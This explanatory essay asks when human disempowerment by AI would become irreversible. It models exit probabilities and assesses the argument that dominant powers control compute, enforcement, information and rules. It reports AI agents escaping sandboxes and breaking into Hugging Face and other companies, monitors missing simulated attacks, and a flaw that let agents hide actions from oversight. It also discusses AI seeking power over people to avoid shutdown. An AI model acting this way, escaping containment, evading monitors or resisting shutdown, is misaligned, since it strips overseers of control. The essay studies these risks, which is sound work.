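# Control over the means of reversal: what would make human disempowerment by AI irreversible

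## What does it mean for a loss of human power to be irreversible?

Human disempowerment by artificial intelligence (AI) is a hypothesised outcome in which people lose the ability to command resources or influence events because AI systems have taken over most of the work and decisions that used to depend on people. It overlaps with the better-known worry about an AI takeover but is broader, because it does not require AI systems to rebel. A few people who control AI could disempower everyone else, and so could a gradual, unplanned handover to AI systems.

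People have often lost power and later regained it. Conquered peoples have won back their independence, and dictatorships have fallen. The people most worried about AI think a loss of human power to AI might be final, often arguing that the winners would also control the means of reversal: the computing power, police and armies, information and electoral rules that the losers would need to undo the result. Writers on the subject use "final", "permanent" and "irreversible" to mean several different things, so we need to define the term before we can assess that argument.

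### What people would lose

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account. It defines humans as disempowered once they are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", and distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off, and may even grow richer through shares or a basic income, but their say in what the economy produces shrinks towards nothing. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich by standard measures, for instance because AI systems outcompete them for land and energy, or because it is no longer profitable to run supply chains that only humans need.

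On this account, people now hold power in two ways. They exercise explicit control deliberately, by voting, boycotting companies, going on strike and choosing what to buy. Implicit control is a by-product of being useful. A state needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so it has reasons to educate them and avoid enraging them, whether or not it holds elections. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security service. Firms need customers, who have money mostly because other firms need their labour (labour's share of US output has stayed near 60% for over a century). Kulveit and colleagues call the effect of this dependence on people "implicit alignment". They suspect that it does more than voting to keep institutions serving people, though they concede that its importance is hard to judge because nobody has seen a society without it.

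The closest real case is the rentier state, which is funded by oil or similar income instead of taxes and so can give less attention to its citizens. It is only a partial test, because oil states still hire people to guard the wells and run the ministries, so implicit control there is weaker but still substantial.

Explicit control also depends on implicit control. A strike is a deliberate act, but it only hurts an employer who needs the strikers. A vote changes a government because officials and soldiers accept the result. Elections could therefore continue on schedule, with votes counted honestly, after they had lost most of their effect. This matters for reversal because people would also use votes and strikes to try to regain their power.

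### Who would hold power instead

The side that ends up with decisive power could be the AI systems themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts the course of AI, described how this might look in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. In his scenario, one to five companies are left, each running a million copies of its one to three smartest systems. Something like ten minds then decide almost everything, and at present nobody knows how to specify what those minds value.

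Those in control could also be a human group with AI at its command. Kulveit and colleagues describe a state whose surveillance and military units run on AI, allowing it to predict unrest and shut it down before it puts pressure on anyone. Its ruler would have far fewer soldiers and police officers who might refuse an order.

The remaining possibility is automated institutions that nobody controls. Critch and Russell (2023), whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, imagine a "production web" in which companies automate to move faster, then prefer to deal with other automated companies because those deals close faster. Eventually the process sustains itself, and no company in it has a commercial reason to protect human well-being. In this scenario nobody has seized power, and people have nobody to negotiate with or overthrow.

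People could lose power without anyone gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, enough disruption could deprive people of control even if the AI systems gained none. Control is also relative to a person or group, so a ruler with an automated army has plenty of it while the ruler's subjects have very little.

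"Disempowerment" and the more common term "loss of control" mean different things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by a large international group of experts, defines loss of control as AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control". A dictatorship run with obedient AI doesn't meet this definition, however little power it leaves to everybody else, because the dictator still controls the AI. The report's chapter also concentrates on systems that actively undermine oversight and mostly sets aside cases where people simply come to rely on AI for too much. Its finding that experts disagree widely is about this narrower set of scenarios. Some experts think extinction is plausible, while others expect AI never to acquire the necessary abilities.

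### A model with two states

Suppose that either people or the dominant side holds power at any given time. In each year of the dominant side's rule, people regain power with a fixed probability *p*, called the exit probability. The chance that people are still out of power after *n* years is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Let *W* be the average number of years until people regain power. One year always passes, and with probability 1 − *p* people are still out of power and face the same average wait again, so *W* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*W*, which gives *W* = 1/*p*.

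| Exit probability per year | Average wait | Still shut out after 100 years | Still shut out after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 years | 13% | practically 0% |
| 0.5% | 200 years | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 99% | 90% |
| 0 | no end | 100% | 100% |

Only the bottom row describes an absorbing state, which a system never leaves once it has entered. At 0.01%, escape is still possible, but people alive today and their great-grandchildren are unlikely to see it, so the state is practically irreversible. Claims about real societies can hardly mean more than that, because nobody could show that an arrangement of power among living people has an exit probability of exactly zero. Even *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), which argues that advanced AI could make institutions last for millions of years, lists events that would end them, such as contact with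 a stronger alien civilisation.

The same work contains a simple argument for why exits matter so much over long periods. If society has a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will almost certainly end up in one given enough time. For example, if people have a 1% chance each year of losing power and, once they have lost it, a 2% chance each year of regaining it, society spends about a third of its time with people out of power over the long run. If the chance of regaining power is only 0.01%, that share rises to 99%, even though the risk of losing power is the same.

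A constant *p* probably overstates the chance of recovery, because a dominant side can use its time in power to make its position safer. *AGI and Lock-in* describes an actor that at first secures only enough stability to last a few decades, then uses those decades to secure more. If the annual exit probability starts at 2% and halves every ten years, it never reaches zero, but the chance that people ever regain power is only about 33%. Of those 33 percentage points, 30 fall in the first thirty years.

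Waiting to see whether a reversal happens is also a very slow way to learn how likely one is. Someone who initially considers annual exit probabilities of 2% and 0.01% equally likely, and then sees no reversal for twenty years, should still give only 60% to the lower figure. There is also just one history to observe, so *AGI and Lock-in* has to define the probabilities it needs as those of an imaginary observer who has seen millions of civilisations like this one. Any case for practical irreversibility therefore has to rest on what makes *p* high or low.

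### Permanent, costly or unwanted

The exit probability can be low for different reasons. People may have no way to undo the loss, they may have a way that requires sacrifices nobody has been willing to make, or they may be able to undo it easily but not want to.

Expert bodies tend to merge the first two. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as a situation in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The report's 2025 edition used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still uses that phrase, and applies it both to control that people cede passively and to control that AI systems actively undermine. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) noted in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* that the older phrase leaves open whether a loss counts if recovery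 is very hard but possible. The new wording includes such losses, which makes the definition clearer but means that "loss of control" no longer implies permanence.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes extremely costly recovery from impossible recovery because they call for different preparations. If recovery is extremely costly, governments need a plan to cut the data centres, networks or power supply that the AI depends on, then remove the threat before switching anything back on. In the worst class of incident, the plan accepts catastrophic collateral damage. If recovery is impossible, only work done beforehand is useful, such as fitting energy infrastructure with physical shutdown controls that only humans can operate, in the hope that recovery would then be possible, even if ruinous.

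Gruetzemacher's scheme places gradual disempowerment among the *costly* cases. Kulveit and colleagues call the same process "effectively irreversible", and elsewhere "permanent", without saying whether the two terms mean different things. Gruetzemacher argues that an accidental loss of control has no adversary behind it, so the process stops once somebody breaks the links between the systems involved. That seems right for a runaway market but is much less convincing for disempowerment, which he describes as people losing survival skills or being unable to decide together to switch the systems off. Breaking the links would not restore those skills, and people would still have to agree to break them.

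Stopping a harm is different from recovering from it. Stix and colleagues rate scenarios by severity and persistence, and define persistence as how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They compare this to stopping a row of dominoes partway, which leaves out the work of standing the fallen ones up again, the part that corresponds to regaining power. In the 130 works they reviewed, they found 12 passages with a scenario concrete enough to plot, and they used one estimate of economic loss to place each scenario on both scales. Their graph therefore could not have shown a mild but permanent loss. Relative disempowerment would be such a loss, but they left disempowerment out of their study as too uncertain.

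A change may also last because nobody wants to undo it. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) used the term "lock-in" for the point at which key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". *AGI and Lock-in* rejects that definition because it depends on who is supposed to be able to make the change. If those in power were built to dislike certain changes, it is unclear whether those changes are impossible for them or just unattractive. To avoid this question, the paper defines a feature of the long-run future as locked in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty about it before, and far fewer possibilities retain a non-trivial probability afterwards. Human extinction meets this definition, and so might a constitution that no one ever again wishes to amend.

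Finnveden et al. acknowledge that the definition does not distinguish a rash decision from the settled view of a thoughtful society that remains open to argument. This is a serious gap when the definition is applied to disempowerment. One population might keep an AI-run government after reviewing it freely every few years, while another keeps it because AI-written media have taught people to love it. Both may have the same tiny probability of ending the arrangement, but the first population has not lost its power. A better test is whether the arrangement would change if people came to want it changed, though even this fails when the dominant side influences what people want.

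### Why it could be too late before anyone notices

Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, argued that people trying to prevent an AI takeover should care about the point of no return, when they lose the ability to reduce the risk significantly. That point might come years before the visible event people picture as a takeover, with machines giving orders and holding a monopoly on force.

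He gives three examples. In the first, a superhuman AI system is still confined, but nobody knows how to make its goals match human ones, rival developers are about to release their own systems, and there is no time to persuade them not to. The conquest may still take years, but nothing can stop it at this point. In the second, fairly weak AI systems have spread through the economy and make so much money that political opposition blocks any slowdown. In the third, AI persuasion tools have damaged public debate so badly that there is no hope of convincing governments or AI developers to take the danger seriously.

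These examples add a third state to the model, between the original two. In this state, people still govern and an outsider would see nothing wrong, but every path leads to disempowerment. Once people enter it, they can move between this state and disempowerment but can't leave the pair, and the visible takeover only moves them from the first to the second.

The first example comes close to describing such a trap, if we assume the rivals cannot be stopped. The other two situations seem hard to reverse rather than impossible, since a bad enough accident can overturn political opposition and a confused public may come to think clearly again. Kokotajlo allows that influence might fade over several years rather than vanish in a day, and that the fading may already have begun. *AGI and Lock-in* likewise describes societies that grow steadily more stable without any sharp moment of lock-in.

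If the loss is gradual, the point of no return is a threshold that somebody has to choose. Suppose the dominant side's exit probability starts at 2% and halves every decade. The chance that people will ever regain power falls to 18% after ten years and below 10% after twenty. Two observers who agree on these figures could still date the point of no return ten years apart, if one sets the threshold at 20% and the other at 10%.

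## Why would control over the means of reversal make the loss permanent?

One account of what would push the exit probability down is that the winners would control the means of reversal. Set out as premises, this control argument runs:

1. Undoing a distribution of power takes certain means: compute, enforcement, information and the rules of contest.
2. The dominant side can come to hold these means, or at least keep the weaker side from using them.
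3. It has reason to use them to keep its position.
4. So the exit probability falls towards zero.

The dominant side here is either AI systems with their own goals or a human group that commands AI. The argument applies poorly to automated institutions that nobody steers, because nobody in them is trying to keep power.

The conclusion does not strictly follow from the premises. A ruler can hold all four means, badly want to stay, and still lose because the generals fall out with each other or the opposition finds a way back to power that nobody thought to guard. The control argument therefore also has to assume that the means work when the dominant side uses them and that they cover every way back.

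### Where the premises come from

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make nearly all of this argument in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. They define permanent human disempowerment as the permanent loss of meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and of "realistic mechanisms for restoring it". In their scenario, people hand consequential decisions to AI and gradually lose influence, but the loss becomes permanent only once the mechanisms for restoring that influence are also gone. They call for separate evidence for each stage, including a reason why restoration would remain unachievable.

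In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales (2024) suggests why AI systems might seek power over people. He separates "power-to", the capacity to do many different things, from "power-over", the ability to make others do what they otherwise wouldn't. Money and technology give a system power-to, which is useful for almost any goal. Gaining it need not leave anyone else worse off. A researcher who cures cancer, for example, gets rich and leaves other people healthier and more capable. But a system that wants power-to may also want power over people, partly to use their labour and partly because they might otherwise switch it off or build a competitor. Preventing such interference is the motive in the third premise.

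The strength of the motive depends on the system's goals. A system that only has to advise on one share purchase in the next minute has little reason to guard anything for decades, but one that wants to make as much money as possible forever might treat even slight human interference as a threat. Bales thinks it is an open question whether AI systems will have such broad goals. He also doubts that force would always be the best way to deal with people, because they would retaliate, perhaps with their own AI systems. Trading with people could be safer for the system, and if so, it is harder to show that AI power would leave humans powerless.

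The motive is much easier to establish with human rulers. In *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, the law professors Levinson and Sachs (2015) start from the observation that people who win in politics then have to protect the win from reversal. They define entrenchment as making political change harder than it otherwise would, or should, be. Courts mostly look for it in formal rules, such as voting laws or statutes that claim to be unrepealable. Levinson and Sachs argue that politicians get the same result by other means, and call this functional entrenchment. In 2011, for example, Wisconsin's Republican legislature weakened its opponents without changing anyone's right to vote. It sharply restricted public-sector unions, which generally help Democrats win elections, and exempted the unions that had endorsed the Republican governor.

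They also imagine a coalition that wants its climate policy to survive an election defeat. It could amend the constitution, pass a law that forbids its own repeal, tilt the election rules, or set up a market in emission permits so that permit holders lobby to keep the policy. These options are more or less interchangeable to the coalition, which can try another if a court blocks one.

*Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008) models the same substitution formally. It distinguishes legal power, which political institutions assign, from actual power, which people can build up by investing in it. A reform that changes who holds legal power also creates incentives to invest in actual power, and this investment can partly or even fully offset the reform. One possible result is a "captured democracy", which survives as a democracy but chooses economic institutions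 that favour an elite. Giving people back their votes might therefore restore very little of their control. The amount restored would depend on the cost of actual power. AI could plausibly make surveillance or lobbying cheaper for whoever has the most compute, though the model does not cover AI.

These political works describe a motive for controlling the means of reversal and several methods of doing so. They don't show that this control would make the loss permanent, since the parties and elites in them all depend on other people's cooperation.

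### Steps or alternative routes?

The protection the dominant side gets from holding one of the means of reversal depends on how the weaker side would have to use them. The following numbers are illustrative.

Suppose that to regain power, people must find out what has happened, agree on a response, get past whoever enforces the present order, and take over the data centres. If each step has a 50% chance of succeeding in a given decade, the chance of completing all four is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If the dominant side reduces the chance of just one step to 1% and leaves the others unchanged, the overall chance falls to 0.5³ × 0.01, or 0.125%.

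Now suppose people have four independent routes to regaining power (an election, a general strike, a mutiny, or help from a foreign power), and any one of them would be enough. If each has a 20% chance of succeeding per decade, all four fail with probability 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so people have a 59% chance of regaining power. If the dominant side closes three routes completely, it still has a 20% chance of losing power each decade. To reach the 0.125% it achieved above by blocking a single step, it would have to cut each of the four routes from 20% to about 0.03%.

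| Illustrative arrangement | Chance of regaining power per decade | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Four steps, all necessary, 50% each | 6.25% | 160 years |
| Same, with one step cut to 1% | 0.125% | 8,000 years |
| Four routes, any one sufficient, 20% each | 59% | 17 years |
| Same, with three routes closed | 20% | 50 years |
| One shared step at 50%, then four routes at 20% | 30% | 34 years |
| Same, with the shared step cut to 1% | 0.6% | 1,700 years |

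The main question is therefore whether people need all of the means of reversal or only one. If they need compute, enforcement, information and fair rules all at once, the dominant side can block reversal by controlling whichever is easiest to control. If any one of them would be enough, it has to keep control of all four indefinitely.

The last two rows of the table are probably the most realistic. Chin and colleagues argue that anyone in control of something has a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and that a failure in any part of the loop can make them lose control. By that reasoning, any single attempt to regain power is a sequence of steps. But a parliament, a union and a group of officers could each make their own attempt, giving people alternative routes to regaining power. A step that every attempt depends on would therefore matter most. Private communication could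 be such a step, because a strike and a mutiny both need organisers who can talk without the dominant side listening.

Real routes to reversal are rarely independent, which favours the dominant side. The crisis that starts a general strike, for example, may also make soldiers mutiny. In the extreme case, where all four routes succeed or fail together, having four is no better than having one, and the chance of reversal drops from 59% to 20%.

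The dominant side may also have more than one way to keep power. The coalition in Levinson and Sachs's example needs only one of its methods to work. If a ruler could stay in power with any one of the four means, opponents would have to take away all four. For example, an opposition that wins an election under fair rules has gained little if automated police still obey the loser.

### How fast the exit probability has to fall

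Even if the premises are right and the exit probability falls towards zero, people might still be certain to regain power eventually, because whether the loss is permanent depends on how fast that probability falls.

If *p*ₜ is the exit probability in year *t*, the chance that people never regain power is the product of the yearly chances of staying shut out, (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)…. As long as no *p*ₜ equals 1, this product stays above zero only if the exit probabilities add up to a finite total. In the earlier example, where the exit probability starts at 2% a year and halves every decade, the total is 10 × (2% + 1% + 0.5% + …) = 40%, so the chance of never getting out is about e^(−0.4), or two-thirds.

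In a slower decline, the yearly chance of regaining power might be 2% in the first decade, half of that in the second, a third of it in the third, a quarter in the fourth, and so on. This chance also falls towards zero, but the sum of the yearly chances grows without limit, so people are certain to regain power eventually. However, about 55% of societies on this path would still be shut out of power after a century, and 35% after a thousand years.

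With halving, each decade in power doubles the average wait implied by the current exit probability, while in the slower case each decade adds fifty years to it. Strict permanence therefore requires compounding entrenchment, in which the power a side holds now helps it gain still more security later. Levinson and Sachs describe a process of this kind in ordinary politics, where a policy enriches a group that then defends and extends the policy.

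It is much less clear whether the exit probability could keep falling indefinitely. The dominant side may run out of easy ways to make itself safer, and recurring shocks such as succession crises may keep the probability above some minimum. If that minimum is fixed above zero, however low, the loss would be at most practically irreversible.

### Three rival explanations

Lost power might stay lost for reasons that have little to do with who holds the means of reversal. Bales distinguishes three forms of disempowerment, and each could last for a different reason:

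- **Domination** is illegitimate power over people, whether or not they live comfortably.
- **Incapacitation** is the loss of people's capacity to build a good life, for instance because they can't get food, shelter or company.
- **Disenfranchisement** is humanity's loss of influence over the direction civilisation takes.

Perhaps the size of the power gap determines whether the loss is permanent. If AI systems were vastly more capable than people, they could retake any means of reversal that people seized, and would hardly need to guard it. Bales makes a related point about motive. Weak systems could not gain power over people, while very strong ones would have little use for human labour and little to fear from human resistance. The reasons for dominating people therefore apply most clearly in a "Goldilocks zone" between the two, and Bales is unsure that such a zone exists. He also notes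 that domination might be temporary, with a system controlling people only until it no longer needs to.

A dominant side guards the means of reversal because it thinks it could lose them, which suggests that the probability of its dominance ending is still well above zero. This is a problem for the argument that control over those means makes the loss permanent. Once the gap in power is so large that the means no longer need guarding, the loss may be as permanent as it will ever get, but because of the size of that gap.

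Even a vast gap in resources doesn't necessarily incapacitate people. Bales imagines AI systems that control most of the galaxy while people keep Earth, because people have weapons terrible enough to make an attack too risky and could still fire them after a first strike. Those weapons keep people from being incapacitated. But people are still disenfranchised, because they have no say in what happens across the rest of the galaxy, and deterring an attack doesn't help them regain one.

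A different explanation is that people can no longer manage without AI. This doesn't require anyone to control the means of reversal, so it is the natural explanation for institutions that nobody steers. Kulveit and colleagues add that the decline in human ability could begin before machines take over the work. Once firms and workers expect AI to do a job, they have less reason to spend money on training people for it, and the resulting shortage of trained people makes automation more necessary. Evidence about skills and institutions would have to settle whether such losses can be repaired, but if they can't, incapacitation would last even under a well-meaning government that had full control over the means of reversal.

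Dependence can lead to control, because arrangements that nobody planned can acquire defenders. Levinson and Sachs describe the US Congress's decision to exempt existing coal-fired power plants from the strict rules of the 1970 Clean Air Act as casual and short-sighted. No one seems to have meant the exemption to last, but it created an interest group that obstructed later measures against pollution and climate change. An economy that drifted into relying on AI could likewise give owners, officials and perhaps AI systems a stake in keeping things as they are, and they would then hold the means of reversal.

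Finally, competition could make the loss permanent even if people everywhere wanted to reverse it and had the means. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close human oversight to lose ground to those that don't. If the same is true of countries, a government that took back control from its AI systems would fall behind its neighbours.

Competition between countries in effect turns alternative routes to reversal, any one of which would be enough, into steps that must all succeed. For example, ten countries might each have an 80% chance of being willing to cut back their AI. If one country could do it alone and keep its independence, it is almost certain that at least one would. If the cutback only holds when all ten take part, the chance is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. But competition can also help people. Bales points out that if several AI systems are competing for power, people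 might ally with some of them against others.

The four explanations imply different outcomes if an elected parliament somehow received a working off-switch for every large data centre in its country. If the obstacle to reversal was control over the means, people there would regain much of their power. If it was the size of the gap, the dominant side would soon take the switch back. If it was dependence, parliament would keep the switch but never dare use it, because hospitals and food deliveries would stop. If it was competition, parliament could use the switch and survive, but the country would lose out to others that had left their systems running.

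Several of these could be true together, which would be worse than any one alone. An off-switch that is both well guarded and ruinous to use is harder to benefit from than one that is only well guarded. The control argument seems strongest for a human group, or for AI systems that are powerful but still have something to fear from people. It is much weaker for AI that is far more capable than people, and weakest for institutions that nobody controls.

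### Is the argument circular?

If "means of reversal" just means whatever would have undone the loss, then a side that controls all of it cannot lose, by definition. The control argument would be true but would not explain why the loss is permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki's definition of permanent disempowerment has this form, since it includes the loss of every realistic means of restoration. That is harmless in a definition, and they state that permanence in any actual case would need its own evidence.

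An observer can check who holds the means of reversal before anyone knows the outcome, by finding out who runs the data centres, whose orders the police follow, who can censor the news and who can rewrite the election law. The control argument then predicts that sides holding more of these four means should lose power less often than sides holding fewer. A ruler who held all four and fell within a few years would count against the argument, as would a regime that held none and lasted for generations.

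This reply works only if the list stays fixed. Suppose a ruler who firmly controls all four means falls because his children quarrel over who should succeed him. Adding "control of the succession" to the list might improve the argument, but the original version would still be wrong about this case. If defenders extended the list after every fall, no case could count against the argument.

An observer also shouldn't treat long survival as proof of control. Many people describe Social Security, the US public pension scheme, as entrenched, but Levinson and Sachs point out that it may simply have stayed popular for eighty years, in which case it is no more entrenched than the law against murder. They say that telling the difference requires a baseline for how easily change would normally happen. One baseline is what a process that followed majority opinion more closely would produce. Another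 is how hard the arrangement was to create. By this second baseline, an unpopular politician whom nobody can remove isn't entrenched if she had to beat an equally advantaged incumbent to win office.

Levinson and Sachs deliberately take people's preferences as given, however they arose, so the comparison with majority opinion fails if the dominant side has shaped what people want. The comparison with the difficulty of creation is safer, and here it means asking whether it is harder for people to regain power than it was for the dominant side to gain it.

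Entrenchment is a matter of degree. Levinson and Sachs doubt that it has clear boundaries, because nearly every political decision leaves later governments with fewer options. Anyone testing the control argument therefore has to measure how much of each means of reversal a side holds, rather than just decide whether its power is entrenched.

### Safety as control over irreversible decisions

In *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, Shu and Wei (2026) base a definition of safety on a version of the control argument. They argue that nobody can prove an advanced AI system will always act correctly, so the aim should be to keep irreversible power subject to human authorisation. They count a decision as irreversible if undoing it would be very hard, whether physically, legally, financially or politically. Their examples include using force and shutting down critical infrastructure.

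One proposal sets three boundaries for AI systems. They must not make irreversible decisions on their own authority. They must not directly control critical resources, such as computing clusters, weapons and energy systems. And they must not expand their own capacity and permissions faster than a slow rate set by outsiders, unless outsiders approve more.

To show that these boundaries would work, Shu and Wei define a quantity they call control mass. For any person, institution or AI system, it is the product

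control mass = *λ* × *ι* × *ρ* × *φ*

where *λ* is the number of decisions per unit of time, *ι* their average impact, *ρ* the number of places where they take effect, and *φ* the share that can change things without anyone else being in a position to reverse them in practice. Whoever has the largest control mass is the effective sovereign. Their theorem states that if the boundaries hold at all times, every AI system's control mass stays below that of the highest human authority.

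As stated, the three boundaries do not guarantee that an AI system's control mass stays below that of humans. Suppose an AI system makes a million easily reversed decisions a day, each with an impact of 1, while a human council makes ten irreversible decisions a day, each with an impact of 10,000. With *ρ* and *φ* set to 1 for both, the system's control mass is 1,000,000 and the council's is 100,000, even though the system stays within all three boundaries. The limit on self-expansion doesn't prevent this, because it caps only the rate of growth, and steady growth at any positive rate eventually exceeds any fixed limit.

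Shu and Wei's proof avoids the problem by considering only "sovereignty-relevant" decisions and resources. The boundaries already exclude AI from these, so the theorem amounts to little more than the claim that people keep the powers AI systems never receive. It assumes that the boundaries stay in place, which is the hard part. Shu and Wei themselves explain why the boundaries would probably erode. An organisation lets AI recommend, then carry out low-risk tasks, then handle exceptions. Each extension saves money immediately, while the resulting loss of human control is diffuse.

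Guarding irreversible decisions may not be enough to prevent that kind of erosion. Each decision might be easy to undo and only the accumulated result hard to reverse, so a rule that sends irreversible decisions to people might never apply. Shu and Wei's formula for accumulated risk gives the chance that at least one of many actions causes an irreversible accident, which is 63% for a million independent actions that each carry a one-in-a-million risk. The formula doesn't cover a gradual loss of power, which can happen without any such accident.

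Their definition of safety also does not specify which humans stay in charge, and neither does the definition of loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A dictator who personally approved every irreversible decision and owned every data centre would satisfy all three boundaries.

The proposal is more useful as a guide to what to measure. Shu and Wei warn that a person who approves machine-made decisions under time pressure, and can't reconstruct the reasons for them, isn't really in control. They suggest tracking how many actions AI tools initiate in software operations and how often people override them. They don't have this data yet, and they call the lack of empirical calibration the framework's most important limitation. A low override rate would also be hard to interpret, since people may let a decision stand because it was good or because they can't judge it.

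## Who can switch off or take back the computers that AI runs on?

Software is easy to copy and hide, but every copy of an AI system needs compute, which means chips, a building to keep them in and electricity to run them. Compute is the most tangible of the means of reversal because these are physical things in particular places, which people can find, cut off or put to other uses.

Switching compute off is easier than taking it back, because cutting a power line takes less skill than running a captured data centre without its staff. But it leaves a country with less compute, which is dangerous if a hostile neighbour still has all of its own. Suppose the dominant side has 90 units of compute and everyone else in the country has 10. Its opponents could match it by shutting down 80 of its units, which would leave the country with 20, or by seizing 40 and using them, which would keep all 100.

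### Operators that halt their own systems

The company that runs an AI system is usually best placed to stop it, and can do so within minutes if it notices a problem. A powerful system runs across many computers, so it has no single off switch (Axios, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, 2026). Companies therefore combine monitoring with the ability to halt particular agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, an AI monitor reads the reasoning that agents write out as they work and alerts staff to anything that looks dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. This is a sensible default because the activity is paused if staff are still unsure.

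In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents operated unchecked on the internet for four days, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), an opinion piece republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. OpenAI then overhauled its procedures. It says its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but this is the company's own judgement, made after it had studied the incident.

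Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published results from testing its monitoring against 40 simulated attacks, each run ten times. The monitoring never caught 20 of them, and caught only 8 every time. It would not have alerted staff to an AI system using one of those 20 methods, so their ability to stop the system quickly would not have helped. Outside testers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found a weakness at OpenAI that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the testers had not verified the fixes.

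### The pauses of 2026

Operators must be willing to stop their systems as well as able to. OpenAI paused training at least twice in 2026. In August, it halted frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a sealed test environment (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). In September, it again stopped training its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, repaired the weaknesses they found, and resumed training after 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). Anthropic also paused some training after Claude models gained unauthorised access to three outside companies during tests.

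Developers can therefore stop, but these were easy cases. The companies chose when to stop and restart. On 1 October, OpenAI restarted training and internal use of its frontier models, and interrupting those activities hurts the company far more than it hurts anyone who relies on its products.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A developer that pauses alone can fall behind its rivals, so competition makes longer pauses hard to sustain.

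Representative Brett Guthrie argued in October that slowing down AI development would be difficult to enforce globally and might leave the United States behind, because "China's not going to stop". MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that Representative Ted Lieu agreed with him about slowing down, though both want developers to maintain a kill switch. Because they would accept an emergency stop for a particular system but not a general slowdown, the switch would be of limited use against a gradual loss of human power.

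A binding agreement could remove the penalty for stopping alone. The accord that leading AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary, so it gives nobody the legal power to make a company stop.

### Orders from governments

The US government has shown that it can get a frontier model switched off without a law written for that purpose. On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department told the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic shut both models off for all customers to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the order was an export control directive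 and that Anthropic shut the models off the same day.

Anthropic disputed the severity of the security flaw behind the order but obeyed. It began restoring access on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) describes the episode as commercially costly and mentions critics who thought it gave Chinese developers time to catch up.

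A single letter thus cut off users everywhere from two of the world's most capable models within a day. However, the models were so new that few customers can have depended on them. The order also left Anthropic with its chips and its copies of the models, and a copy on somebody else's computers would have kept running.

Users outside the United States and their governments had no say in these decisions. When the US government first eased the restrictions, it let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for around 100 US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

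The European Union has a weaker form of control. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to restrict a general-purpose AI model's access to the EU market. This could keep a dangerous model away from Europeans but wouldn't stop it from running in a data centre on another continent.

In the United States, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require covered companies to keep the ability to stop their AI systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. The bill was still in committee in late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It would cover systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train. If an operator offers a system to others, the system must also have earned the operator at least $500 million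 in the previous year. A company that defied an emergency order could be fined $20 million a day. The fine would be ruinous for a company near the $500 million threshold, which earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, but a company earning more than $7.3 billion a year could pay it out of revenue and keep running the system.

The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed two days before sponsors introduced the bill. It applies to incidents outside structured testing and to systems offered to third parties, but the break-in began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. Companies would also have 15 days to report an incident, which is longer than the four days OpenAI's agents were loose.

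Politicians disagree about who should hold the kill switch. FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that Senator John Kennedy wants companies to hold it, not "the federal government or any government". The better choice depends on who might become dominant. A switch held only by companies would not protect against a company that seizes power, and a government with the only switch could disable every rival's AI while keeping its own. If either could stop a system, people would have two ways to shut it down, but there would also be more false alarms and more opportunities for abuse.

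### Cutting off chips and electricity

If an operator won't or can't stop its AI systems, the data centre's owner, its electricity supplier or the police can cut the power. The computers then stop once any backup power runs out. An on-site power station, armed guards or a second data centre abroad could defeat such a shutdown.

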